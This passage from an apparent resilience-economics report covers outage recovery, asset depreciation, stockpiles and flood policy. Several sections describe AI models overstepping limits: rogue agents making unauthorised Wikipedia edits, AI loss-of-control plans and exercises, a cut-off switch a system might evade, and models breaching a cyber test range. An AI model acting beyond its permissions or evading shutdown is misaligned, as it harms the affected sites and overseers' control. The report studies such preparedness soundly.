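In practice, recovery seldom starts immediately. If the hospital stays at 40 percent for five days while engineers work out what happened, then recovers steadily over the next five, it loses the equivalent of 4.5 days of normal service, although the disruption still lasts ten days.

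The measure can be used in the earlier arithmetic. If a lost day costs the hospital $10 million and the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year, cutting the loss from 3 days to 1.5 saves $15 million per attack, or $300,000 a year on average. But the measure treats thirty days at 90 percent of normal as equal to three days at zero, even though people die in the second case while the hospital postpones some routine operations in the first. A hospital therefore needs a separate target for the minimum service it must maintain, such as keeping intensive care open whatever else stops.

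### What has to work

Before anyone can recover from a failure, somebody has to notice it. In October 2026 Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, said that rogue OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to its wikis and sent its systems millions of automated requests (Markovic, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits*). A wiki keeps every earlier version of a page, so an editor can undo a bad change in seconds, but only after spotting it.

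Operators then have to isolate the affected part, staff have to carry on by hand, and engineers need clean backups that the failure could not reach. At all hours, someone on duty needs the authority to shut a system down, or return an AI agent to its previous version, without waiting for board approval. Rolling back the agent does not cancel the drug orders it has already placed, so staff also need a record of everything it did.

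Drills show whether recovery plans work. Wikimedia's *Wikis read-only* (2026) announced one for 28 October, a periodic test in which engineers move every wiki from a data centre in Virginia to one in Texas. People could still read the wikis throughout, but editors would be unable to save changes for a few minutes. The test uses the live system, and the minimum service, reading, was chosen in advance.

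### Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. One victim was Maersk, a Danish company that then held nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the attack hit 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. The IT staff took more than two hours to disconnect the global network, which was far too slow to contain the attack.

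Maersk had three- to seven-day-old backups of most of its servers, but no backups of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may use what on a network. About 150 of these copied one another, on the assumption that any one could replace the others, and NotPetya wiped all but one. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take it offline. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed the drive to a colleague, who carried it to London.

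Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he would have expected to take six months. Meanwhile, staff took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp and taped paper documents to containers. Snabe said volume fell by only 20 percent. If it stayed that low for all ten days, Maersk lost about two days of normal trade, compared with ten if it had stopped completely.

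Maersk still put the damage at $250–300 million, and Greenberg found that some staff spent nearly two months rebuilding software. The company recovered fast because it could pay hundreds of people to work around the clock and because its clerks could manage without computers. It was also very lucky, which other companies can't count on. Before the attack, managers had approved a security overhaul that included stronger internal boundaries, but nobody had carried it out.

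### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike released a faulty update on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then it had affected some 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft, and many of them could no longer start. The incident cost Australia more than A$1 billion, although it involved no attacker and destroyed no data.

The crashed computers could not start and download a correction, so technicians had to go from machine to machine, start each one in a special mode and delete a file. If a disk was encrypted, they first needed a recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July, six days after the update, that 97 percent of its Windows sensors were back online. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

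Airlines with the same problem recovered at very different speeds. American Airlines was close to normal within a day or two. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog of changes, even after the computers restarted. Delta put the cost at around $500 million and blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems. Delta had prepared less well for restoring its service than for restoring its machines.

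### The PHP flaws, October 2026

In the PHP case, people deliberately switched off much of the service. PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, and two flaws in it (together called PHP2Shell) allowed an attacker to take over a server without logging in. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of them had come up in a 2024 audit. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and the small team of maintainers, who decide by consensus, started and abandoned work on a fix several times. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif built working attacks with some help from AI.

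The maintainers and researchers spent months getting patches to the largest hosting companies before releasing them publicly on 21 October. That day, security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). Hundreds of websites went offline, including those of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre.

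Wikimedia took some systems down until it could repair them safely, and some readers temporarily lost access to parts of Wikipedia. The disruption seems to have lasted hours rather than days. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports 3,195 user complaints at 15:35 UTC. The foundation did not link the complaints to the repairs, which it marked complete at 00:30.

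Many operators were slow to respond because they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). An up-to-date list of a company's own software would have saved them hours, and costs very little.

Old software made recovery harder. The wiki of SELFHTML, a German reference site for web designers, ran PHP 7.0, while the patches covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. Its operators took it offline and, because they had skipped updates for years, had to do a full upgrade before bringing it back. Langner (2026) described the upgrade in *SELFHTML-Wiki* on 26 October.

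Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the PHP patches came out, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the release. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) found that attackers compromised 24 firewalls in a campaign across four countries and reached a network linked to the US government. Still, no wave of successful break-ins had followed by the end of October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) attributes this to big hosts receiving patches early and to the flaws being hard to exploit, but warns that millions of servers remained unpatched. The respite may have been short, because on 4 November the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new chained exploit that "ravages servers".

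Flaws that are easier to exploit leave less time to respond. When WordPress, a popular program for running websites, issued an emergency patch on 17 July 2026, attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). A single anonymous request was enough to take over a site. At that speed, organisations can protect themselves only if they patch automatically or allow night staff to take a site offline without asking anyone.

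### Plans for AI emergencies

A highly capable AI system might adapt to the people repairing the damage, which NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update did not do. The published plans for losing control of such a system therefore differ from the responses to those incidents.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher adopts the usual cybersecurity sequence of detecting an incident, verifying it, responding and recovering. He sorts incidents into three classes of severity, which determine how drastic the authorities' response should be, from isolating a few machines to shutting down electricity. He would judge the recovery partly by its speed, and partly by whether legitimate government continues and humanity keeps its long-term choices open.

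Gruetzemacher thinks automatic cut-offs for accidents could be introduced now with little political difficulty. The harsher steps need the kind of legal authority that governments reserve for national security, and settling that authority during an emergency would use up the hours when containment is easiest.

He leaves detection and verification to others. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, offers warning levels for this. At Level 0 nobody has seen any sign of trouble, at Level 1 signs appear only in research or tests, and at Level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The unauthorised edits at Wikimedia look like at least Level 2. Knowing the level is useful only if somebody has decided what a government or company must do when it is reached.

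*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) concentrates on coordination between governments and developers. It also recommends stronger safety cultures and systems designed to be secure from the start, which this report counts as prevention. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US federal government could spot AI threats and respond in time, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios.

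China has gone further in making this official. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a national standards committee published a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. China also classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, which should help if it gives officials an existing chain of command.

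### What people have rehearsed

Most AI exercises so far are tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a crisis. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held its first in June 2024. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI-enabled system, mainly to work out who should share what information with whom. CISA has since held a second, also on working together after an AI security incident, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

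More recent exercises have come mainly from outside government. RAND's Day After AGI series simulates a meeting of the president's top security officials during an AI crisis. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played government departments facing unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, along with signs of foreign interference. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought together emergency-call and police officials to discuss AI threats to their services, and its director called the discussions a "wake-up call". The exercise closest to an ordinary hospital's needs was "AI Interrupted", which the Global Resilience Federation organised for June 2026. The listing in GovEvents' *Operational Resilience Series* describes a free three-hour online event on keeping a minimum service going when AI workflows fail.

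AI companies also rehearse for disasters, but largely to prepare for the politics that would follow. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws passed afterwards. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. They may be wrong about the date, but if they believe it, practising mostly briefings is an odd priority.

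| Task in an AI emergency | Furthest stage of public rehearsal |
|---|---|
| Moving a service to another data centre | Live drills (Wikimedia) |
| Sharing information after an attack on an AI system | Tabletop exercises (CISA) |
| Advising a president during an AI crisis | Tabletop exercises (RAND) |
| Keeping a minimum service when AI workflows fail | Tabletop exercise (Global Resilience Federation) |
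| Shutting down networks or power to stop an AI system | Paper only (Gruetzemacher) |
| Restoring society after such a shutdown | Paper only (Gruetzemacher) |

No one is publicly known to have tried the steps that would matter most in the worst survivable cases, though governments may have held secret exercises that went further. A tabletop exercise can show that two agencies each expect the other to order a shutdown, but it can't show whether the shutdown switch works. A bill in Congress to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both parties, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems, and people have already downloaded many capable models that no company can recall.

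### When nobody remembers how to do it by hand

Maersk kept 80 percent of its volume moving because its clerks understood the job the computers had been doing. An AI agent that handles the whole booking makes the decisions as well as entering the data, so after some years there may be no clerks left who understand the job.

Skills can fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without it in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, but the result is worrying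 for such a short period.

Keeping the fallback costs money, and how much depends on how good it has to be. Suppose AI lets ten hospital pharmacists do the work of fifteen. If the AI fails, ten pharmacists who are in practice can do two-thirds of the normal work, while ten who are out of practice might manage one-third. In a week-long outage, the first group would lose 2.3 days' worth of normal work and the second 4.7.

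If half a day's practice every three months is enough to keep the skill, the pharmacists spend two days a year working at two-thirds speed and lose 0.67 days of output. The practice would make up for that loss if a week-long outage happened once every three and a half years, and probably even if outages were rarer, because the hospital can schedule practice for a quiet day and postpone routine prescriptions. Full service without AI would require all fifteen pharmacists, and paying the extra five would cancel the saving from the AI. So a hospital will nearly always choose a partial fallback, and it should decide beforehand which prescriptions the ten pharmacists would fill first.

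A contract with a second AI supplier is a cheaper alternative to a paper backup, and it may work better than tired pharmacists using paper forms when the fault is in one company's model. It doesn't help if both suppliers build on the same underlying model, or if the authorities shut down the networks to stop a system that has escaped control.

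## How fast does protection wear out, and what does upkeep cost?

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a hospital's generator depreciates by 2 percent a year. A standby diesel generator lasts perhaps 25 years, so 4 percent is probably more accurate. At that rate, the generator is worth 14.3*B* rather than 20*B* if the danger never ends. Other kinds of protection wear out much faster, and a few fail suddenly.

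### Four ways to lose protection

A backup generator can fail in all four ways. It decays physically as its batteries corrode and its seals harden. The diesel in its tank expires, as medicines do. It becomes obsolete when the threat improves, for example when hackers learn to reach its controls over the network and keep a working machine from starting. Institutional forgetting happens after quiet years, when a new manager cancels the test runs or nobody on the night shift remembers how to switch over.

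The yearly rates of decay and obsolescence are added together. If decay takes 4 percent of the generator's usefulness a year and obsolescence takes another 3 percent, the total is 7 percent, and the generator is worth 10*B* if the danger never ends.

Repairs deal with decay, and replacing stock on schedule deals with expiry. Neither helps against obsolescence, which requires a new design. Forgetting is cheap to prevent but hard to notice, because the people who would have to act have lost interest. American hospitals must test their emergency generators under load every month, so a manager can't quietly drop the tests.

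### What an asset must earn

Suppose upkeep holds an asset in working order indefinitely. Let *K* be the build cost and *u* the yearly upkeep as a share of it. The asset then brings in *B* − *uK* a year, and with discount rate *r* and a yearly chance *h* that the danger ends, it is worth (*B* − *uK*)/(*r* + *h*) today. That exceeds the build cost only if

*B*/*K* > *r* + *u* + *h*

So the yearly benefit must exceed the discount rate plus upkeep plus the yearly chance that the danger ends, with benefit and upkeep both measured as shares of build cost. For an asset that costs $1 million to build and $50,000 a year to maintain, at a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit must exceed $80,000 a year if the danger never ends and $280,000 if it has a 20 percent chance of ending each year. Upkeep replaces depreciation in the earlier formula, but if the asset loses usefulness despite upkeep, the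 sum should include both.

Maintaining an asset is easier to justify than building it. The $1 million can't be recovered, so if the asset would soon be useless without maintenance, upkeep is worthwhile in any year when the asset brings in more than $50,000. If it was right to build the asset, it is right to maintain it, unless the danger has shrunk or the asset has turned out to work badly. Yet governments often pay for building but not for upkeep.

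### Masks and medicines

The US Strategic National Stockpile is a federal reserve of drugs and medical supplies. During the 2009 flu pandemic it gave out 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that block most airborne particles, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The manufacturers' trade group urged the government to restock immediately, but the government never did so on any significant scale. The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year and gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* reported in 2020, when shops were running out of masks because of Covid-19.

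By then officials counted about 12 million N95s in the stockpile, plus 5 million that might have expired. They thought a full-blown pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks in a year. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the US health department, later found that the stockpile had not been positioned to respond effectively. Expiry caused some of the shortfall, but the failure to reorder caused far more.

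Purchases for the whole reserve suggest that about a tenth of it expired or was used each year, if its size held steady. The health department committed nearly $5 billion to supplies between fiscal 2015 and 2021, excluding Covid-19 money, according to HSToday. That is about $700 million a year, or 10 percent of the roughly $7 billion inventory reported in RAPS's *CDC National Stockpile of Medical Products Could be at Risk*. Using the $600 million budget instead gives 9 percent. Both rates are rough because the spending covers new products as well as replacements, and the inventory figure is from a single year.

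The Department of Homeland Security kept a separate stock of protective equipment for its own staff, for which Congress provided $47 million in 2006. *Security agency not prepared for pandemic* (Caldwell, KSL, 2014), citing an internal audit, reported that the department expected all of this equipment to be unusable after 2015. A life of nine years implies a loss of about 11 percent a year, or more if the department bought the equipment later than 2006. Keeping the stock in date would have cost about $5 million a year. But the department had no system for replenishing it, and had bought about 16 million surgical masks without showing that it needed them, according to the same article.

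Expiry dates are conservative. The US military has tested its stored medicines for decades, and in 2006 Robbe Lyon and colleagues reported that 88 percent of the lots tested were good for at least another year, with an average extension of five and a half years. For a drug labelled for three years, an extension of that length cuts depreciation from 33 percent a year to about 12 percent, for the price of a laboratory test. California released 21 million N95s during Covid-19, some of them past their expiry dates, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*.

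Rotating stock is cheaper still. California now requires hospitals to hold three months' supply of masks, gowns and other protective equipment. A hospital that uses its oldest masks first and reorders as it goes never holds a mask much older than three months, so none expire and the only upkeep is storage. This works for anything hospitals use every day, but not for smallpox vaccine. A three-month supply at normal rates of use would also run out much sooner in a pandemic.

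### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed $400 million of "one-time" spending on preparedness, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal*. The proposal included ventilators, antiviral drugs, masks and hospitals in tents. The state bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million. Refreshing their supplies and keeping crews available to set them up cost $1.7 million a year, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. Annual upkeep was therefore 9.3 percent of the purchase price, so the hospitals were not a one-time expense.

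No disaster required the hospitals in their first five years, and in 2011 Governor Jerry Brown, facing a large deficit, cut the money for their upkeep. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) warned that without maintenance they would be "as good as useless", because recalibrating the equipment and updating the medicines would take too long in an emergency. Two years later the state still had no plan to maintain them, and it had withdrawn the only one stationed in Southern California to save money, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013).

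Under the upkeep rule, with a 3 percent discount rate and a permanent risk of earthquakes and pandemics, the hospitals were worth buying if they provided yearly benefits of 12.3 percent of their cost, or $2.25 million. If a disaster requiring them had a 3 percent chance of happening each year, they had to provide $75 million in benefits when it came. At the $10 million per life that American agencies use, this means saving seven or eight people, which seems easy with 600 beds. By 2011 the state had already paid for the hospitals, so keeping them was worthwhile if they would save six people in such a disaster.

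Five years without a disaster were weak evidence that the hospitals weren't needed, since even with a 3 percent chance of disaster each year, that happens 86 percent of the time. Cutting the upkeep saved about $15 million between 2011 and the arrival of Covid-19, less than the hospitals had cost.

The extra hospital beds may not have saved many lives in 2020. The Associated Press reported that California spent $12 million on an emergency hospital in a Sacramento sports arena that treated nine patients that spring, so beds were not always in short supply. The masks and ventilators were probably the greater loss. The wider programme, which included 50 million N95s and 2,400 portable ventilators, cost $200 million and lasted five years, according to Symon (2020). A CalMatters columnist recounted that the state gave equipment away without money to maintain it, and much of it expired. The Hoover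 Institution points out that California did not restore the investment when its revenues surged a few years later. The deficit explains the original cut, but the failure to restore the money can only be explained by forgetting or a change of priorities.

### Swiss shelters

Switzerland has required shelter places for its residents since the 1960s and now has about 9 million, roughly one per person. Most are concrete cellars under ordinary homes. Owners may store wine or skis in them as long as they can clear the space within a few days.

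Swissinfo reported in 2009 that building, maintaining and dismantling Swiss shelters had cost about 170 million francs in 2006, or about 1.4 percent of the shelters' total value of about 12 billion. Upkeep alone must have cost less, since the total included new shelters. The concrete hardly wears, but the ventilators and gas filters do, and if they last about 40 years, they wear out at about 2.5 percent a year. No attack has tested the shelters, so the only results so far are that they still exist and inspectors still check them.

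The Swiss shelters' low upkeep is due in part to concrete and to how the Swiss pay for them. Property owners bear most of the cost, either by building a shelter or by paying into a fund, so the shelters don't have to compete with schools in every annual budget. Even so, the lower house of parliament voted in March 2011 to end the duty to build shelters. The Fukushima nuclear accident happened the same month, and parliament then kept the duty in a reduced form. California's governor was cutting the state's mobile hospitals at about the same time, with no disaster to interrupt the cuts.

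### Proofs that software cannot crash

Digital protection doesn't wear out physically, but it can be very hard to keep current. The most durable kind may be formal verification, in which someone writes down exactly what a program must do and proves mathematically that it does so, and a small, trusted program checks every step of the proof.

Formally verifying software used to be very laborious. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, spent some 20 person-years on its proof. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described work with the company Theorem in which Claude models proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The models started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each test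 into a statement covering every input up to a set size. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

A proof of this kind rules out every crash it covers, even if attackers invent new methods, so better attackers don't wear it out. But each proof applies to one compiled version of the software and expires with the next update unless somebody proves the new version too. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that one awkward change, to less than 5 percent of the code, took about a person-year to verify again. At one such change a year, upkeep would take about 5 percent of the original labour. AI should greatly reduce that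 labour, but the 123 libraries have had their proofs for only six weeks, too short a time for any record of upkeep.

The proofs also cover only 239 entry points into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, add that as proofs get cheaper, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. For example, a hospital server might never crash and still give patient records to any visitor. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. For a hospital, a proof removes some ways of breaking in until the software changes, but leaves others open.

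### Detectors of AI-generated media

A detector of fake video or audio learns the traces that existing generators leave. New generators leave different traces, so each release makes the detector less effective.

In 2025, Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues tested deepfake detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake media that circulated online in 2024. They measured how often each detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent is guessing. The leading open-source detectors scored 50 percent lower on video, 48 percent lower on audio and 45 percent lower on images than they had on older test sets. A drop that large from a nearly perfect score leaves a detector close to guessing.

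Age explains only part of the drop, because the older datasets came largely from laboratories and fakes in circulation are messier. If age explained the whole drop, and a detector kept a tenth of its advantage over guessing after five years, that advantage would shrink by roughly 40 percent a year. Retraining on the new fakes helped, but not enough to match human forensic analysts. A detector is therefore close to a yearly expense, with a retraining bill each time the fakes improve.

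### Protection that fails overnight

Encryption protects hospital records, bank transfers and software updates, and it weakens suddenly rather than gradually. Cryptographers attack a method for decades without success, and then one of them finds a flaw that may weaken it everywhere at once.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the protection had always been weaker than people thought and had not worn out. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to the newer standards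 in the first half of 2027, a move that had been several years away.

The upkeep rule can treat a sudden break as a yearly chance of failure. A cipher with a 3 percent chance of failing each year has the same average value as a machine that loses 3 percent of its usefulness a year. But generators fail one at a time, while a broken cipher exposes every hospital that uses it. A broken cipher also exposes data it protected in the past, since anyone who copied a hospital's encrypted records ten years ago could then read them. A generator that breaks down tomorrow has still supplied power until then.

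Nobody knows what yearly chance of a break to assume now. If the affected methods had held for 40 years, their record would suggest about 2.5 percent, but for nearly all of that time only people were searching for flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the era of quantum computers. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK was still a candidate for standardization and no production system used it, so no deployed systems had to be replaced.

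In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems to the new cryptographic standards would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, roughly as much per year as supplies for the medical stockpile. An organisation that knows where it uses each cipher, and can swap one for another without rebuilding its systems, will pay less for each replacement, and that ability may last longer than any particular cipher.

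The networks that governments build to test AI hacking skills have gone out of date even faster. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, ending with Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that network as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

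Zero Energy, a UK cyber test, took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in all 12 runs in November, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold "a lot longer". The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

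Zero Energy lost its value for ranking the strongest models on first use, though it can still identify weaker ones, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The result is more worrying for real networks, because the design followed many of the practices that security agencies recommend to hospitals and companies. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. A hospital with alert staff would be harder to break into, but its defences have probably become considerably less effective since April, even if they haven't changed.

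### A rough ranking

The table lists these assets from most to least durable. The last two columns use the upkeep rule, with a 3 percent discount rate, to show the yearly benefit an asset must provide, as a share of its build cost, to be worth buying.

| Asset | Main way it is lost | Yearly loss or upkeep | Benefit needed if the danger never ends | If it ends at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
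| Swiss shelters | Decay | 1.4% at most | 4% | 24% |
| Diesel generator | Decay | About 4%, before servicing | 7% | 27% |
| Proof of a program like seL4 | Expiry when the software changes | About 5% | 8% | 28% |
| California's mobile hospitals | Forgetting | 9.3% | 12% | 32% |
| US medical stockpile | Expiry | About 10% | 13% | 33% |
| Homeland Security's protective equipment | Expiry and forgetting | About 11% | 14% | 34% |
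| Detectors of AI-generated media | Obsolescence | Perhaps 40% | 43% | 63% |
| Cryptography | Sudden obsolescence | No steady rate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test network for the strongest models | Sudden obsolescence | Everything, on first use | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The last two columns differ by a factor of six for a Swiss shelter but only about 1.5 for a detector. Whether a protection faces an opponent who learns predicts how long it lasts better than whether it is prevention or resilience. Generators and shelters fit the idea that resilience outlasts prevention, but proofs are prevention and are near the top of the table, and a stock of medicines is resilience and loses a tenth of its value a year. A shelter's concrete has to resist only weather and damp, while a detector has to resist people who are trying to fool it with tools that improve every few months. A proof holds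 up against them only because it covers every input in advance.

Several of the assets that matter most for AI are too new for anyone to know how fast they wear out. They include training methods that stop a model from helping hackers, techniques for supervising AI agents, emergency cut-offs for those agents, and schemes for sharing AI incident reports. An incident-reporting scheme would probably last as long as its staff and funding do. A cut-off switch might hold up as well as a generator against ordinary faults, but only as well as a detector if the system is trying to avoid it.

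How fast a training method depreciates depends mainly on the chance that it still works on the next model. If a developer releases one major model a year, a method with a 90 percent chance of carrying over depreciates at about 10 percent a year, like the medical stockpile. A method with a 50 percent chance depreciates at 50 percent a year, faster than a detector. If developers published how well old methods worked on each new model, four or five releases would give a first estimate of this chance.

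## What did the Netherlands change when it accepted that floods would keep coming?

More than half of the Netherlands could flood from the sea or the big rivers, and nobody expects the threat to end. Local water boards have taxed residents to pay for dikes since the thirteenth century. For seventy years, Dutch governments have spent mainly on prevention that lasts, and have added resilience mostly where dikes are poor value for money. This suggests that a permanent hazard does not by itself call for resilience.

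### The 1953 flood and the height of a dike

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the southwest and killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The government appointed a commission within weeks, and parliament passed the Delta Act in 1958. Over four decades, engineers closed most of the southwestern estuaries with dams and storm surge barriers, which left a much shorter coast to defend. The Eastern Scheldt barrier, finished in 1986, cost about €2.5 billion to build and costs around €17 million a year to maintain. That annual cost is 0.7 percent of the building cost, half the rate for the Swiss shelters.

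The commission also had to decide how high the dikes should be. David van Dantzig, a mathematician who advised it, published a method in 1956 in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*. A higher dike costs more but lets through fewer floods, so he looked for the height at which the building cost plus the expected damage from all future floods is lowest. If a flood has a yearly chance *p* and does damage *V*, the expected loss is *pV* a year. A loss of that size every year without end is worth *pV*/*r* today, where *r* is the discount rate. Raising a dike by *X* metres, at a cost of *k* per metre, then has a total cost of

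*kX* + *p*₀ × e^(−α*X*) × *V*/*r*

where *p*₀ is the yearly flood chance at the present height and α measures how quickly floods become rarer as the dike rises.

Suppose a polder, which is low land enclosed by dikes, has €10 billion of property and a 1 in 250 chance of flooding each year. Suppose also that each extra metre of dike height costs €100 million and makes floods ten times rarer, and that the discount rate is 3 percent. Amounts in the table are in millions of euros.

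| Extra height | Building cost | Expected flood damage if the danger never ends | Total cost if the danger never ends | Total cost if it ends at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,333 | 1,333 | 174 |
| 0.6 m | 60 | 335 | 395 | 104 |
| 1.0 m | 100 | 133 | 233 | 117 |
| 1.5 m | 150 | 42 | 192 | 155 |
| 2.0 m | 200 | 13 | 213 | 202 |

Dividing by *r* alone assumes that the hazard is permanent. If it had a yearly chance *h* of disappearing, the divisor would be *r* + *h*, as it was for the hospital's generator. If the danger is permanent, the polder should raise its dikes by 1.5 metres, which leaves a yearly flood chance of roughly 1 in 8,000. If the danger lasts five years on average, the polder should add 0.6 metres and accept a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000. A longer danger therefore justifies more prevention here, but the calculation compares only dikes of different heights,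 so it doesn't show whether raised houses or shelters would be a better use of the money.

Van Dantzig allowed for sinking land and growing wealth, but later economists corrected his treatment of growth. Carel Eijgenraam of CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, showed in 2006 that in a growing economy the expected yearly loss should stay within a fixed range, so the flood chance has to keep falling. If the property in the polder doubled in value every 35 years, the flood chance would have to halve in that time, which would mean raising the dike by another 30 centimetres. Because each project has fixed costs, it is cheaper to raise the dike in one large step every few decades than to add a little every year.

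### Room for the rivers

In December 1993 the Meuse flooded parts of Limburg, the country's southernmost province. Early in 1995 the Rhine and the Meuse rose so high that the authorities doubted the river dikes would hold and evacuated about 250,000 people. The dikes held. The government first paid for rapid dike strengthening, and then for a programme called Room for the River, which cost about €2.3 billion and mostly finished by 2019.

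At more than thirty places, engineers lowered floodplains, dug side channels or moved dikes inland. Near Nijmegen they moved a dike back 350 metres and dug a second channel, which lowers the river's peak level there by about 35 centimetres. The programme raised the safe capacity of the Rhine's branches from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second.

Officials presented this as a shift from fighting the water to making space for it. But a wider river is still prevention if the failure is water reaching people's homes, because it makes that less likely. A few parts of the programme were resilience, such as in the Overdiep polder, where farmers moved their houses and barns onto mounds so that the Meuse could flood the fields about once every 25 years. The river floods also led to a 1998 law under which the state helps pay for disaster damage, because ordinary Dutch insurance did not cover it.

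### Three layers and new standards

The National Water Plan of 2009 set out three layers of flood safety. Prevention came first. The second layer was land use, such as keeping hospitals off the lowest ground, and the third was crisis management, such as evacuation. In this report's terms, the second layer is resilience and the third is response.

The largest decisions since then have again been about dikes. In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised making the legal standards at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion. In a 2014 paper, *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding*, Eijgenraam, Jarl Kind and colleagues checked this advice with a modern version of Van Dantzig's method and found that stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions. Following their findings instead of the committee's advice saved about €7.8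 billion.

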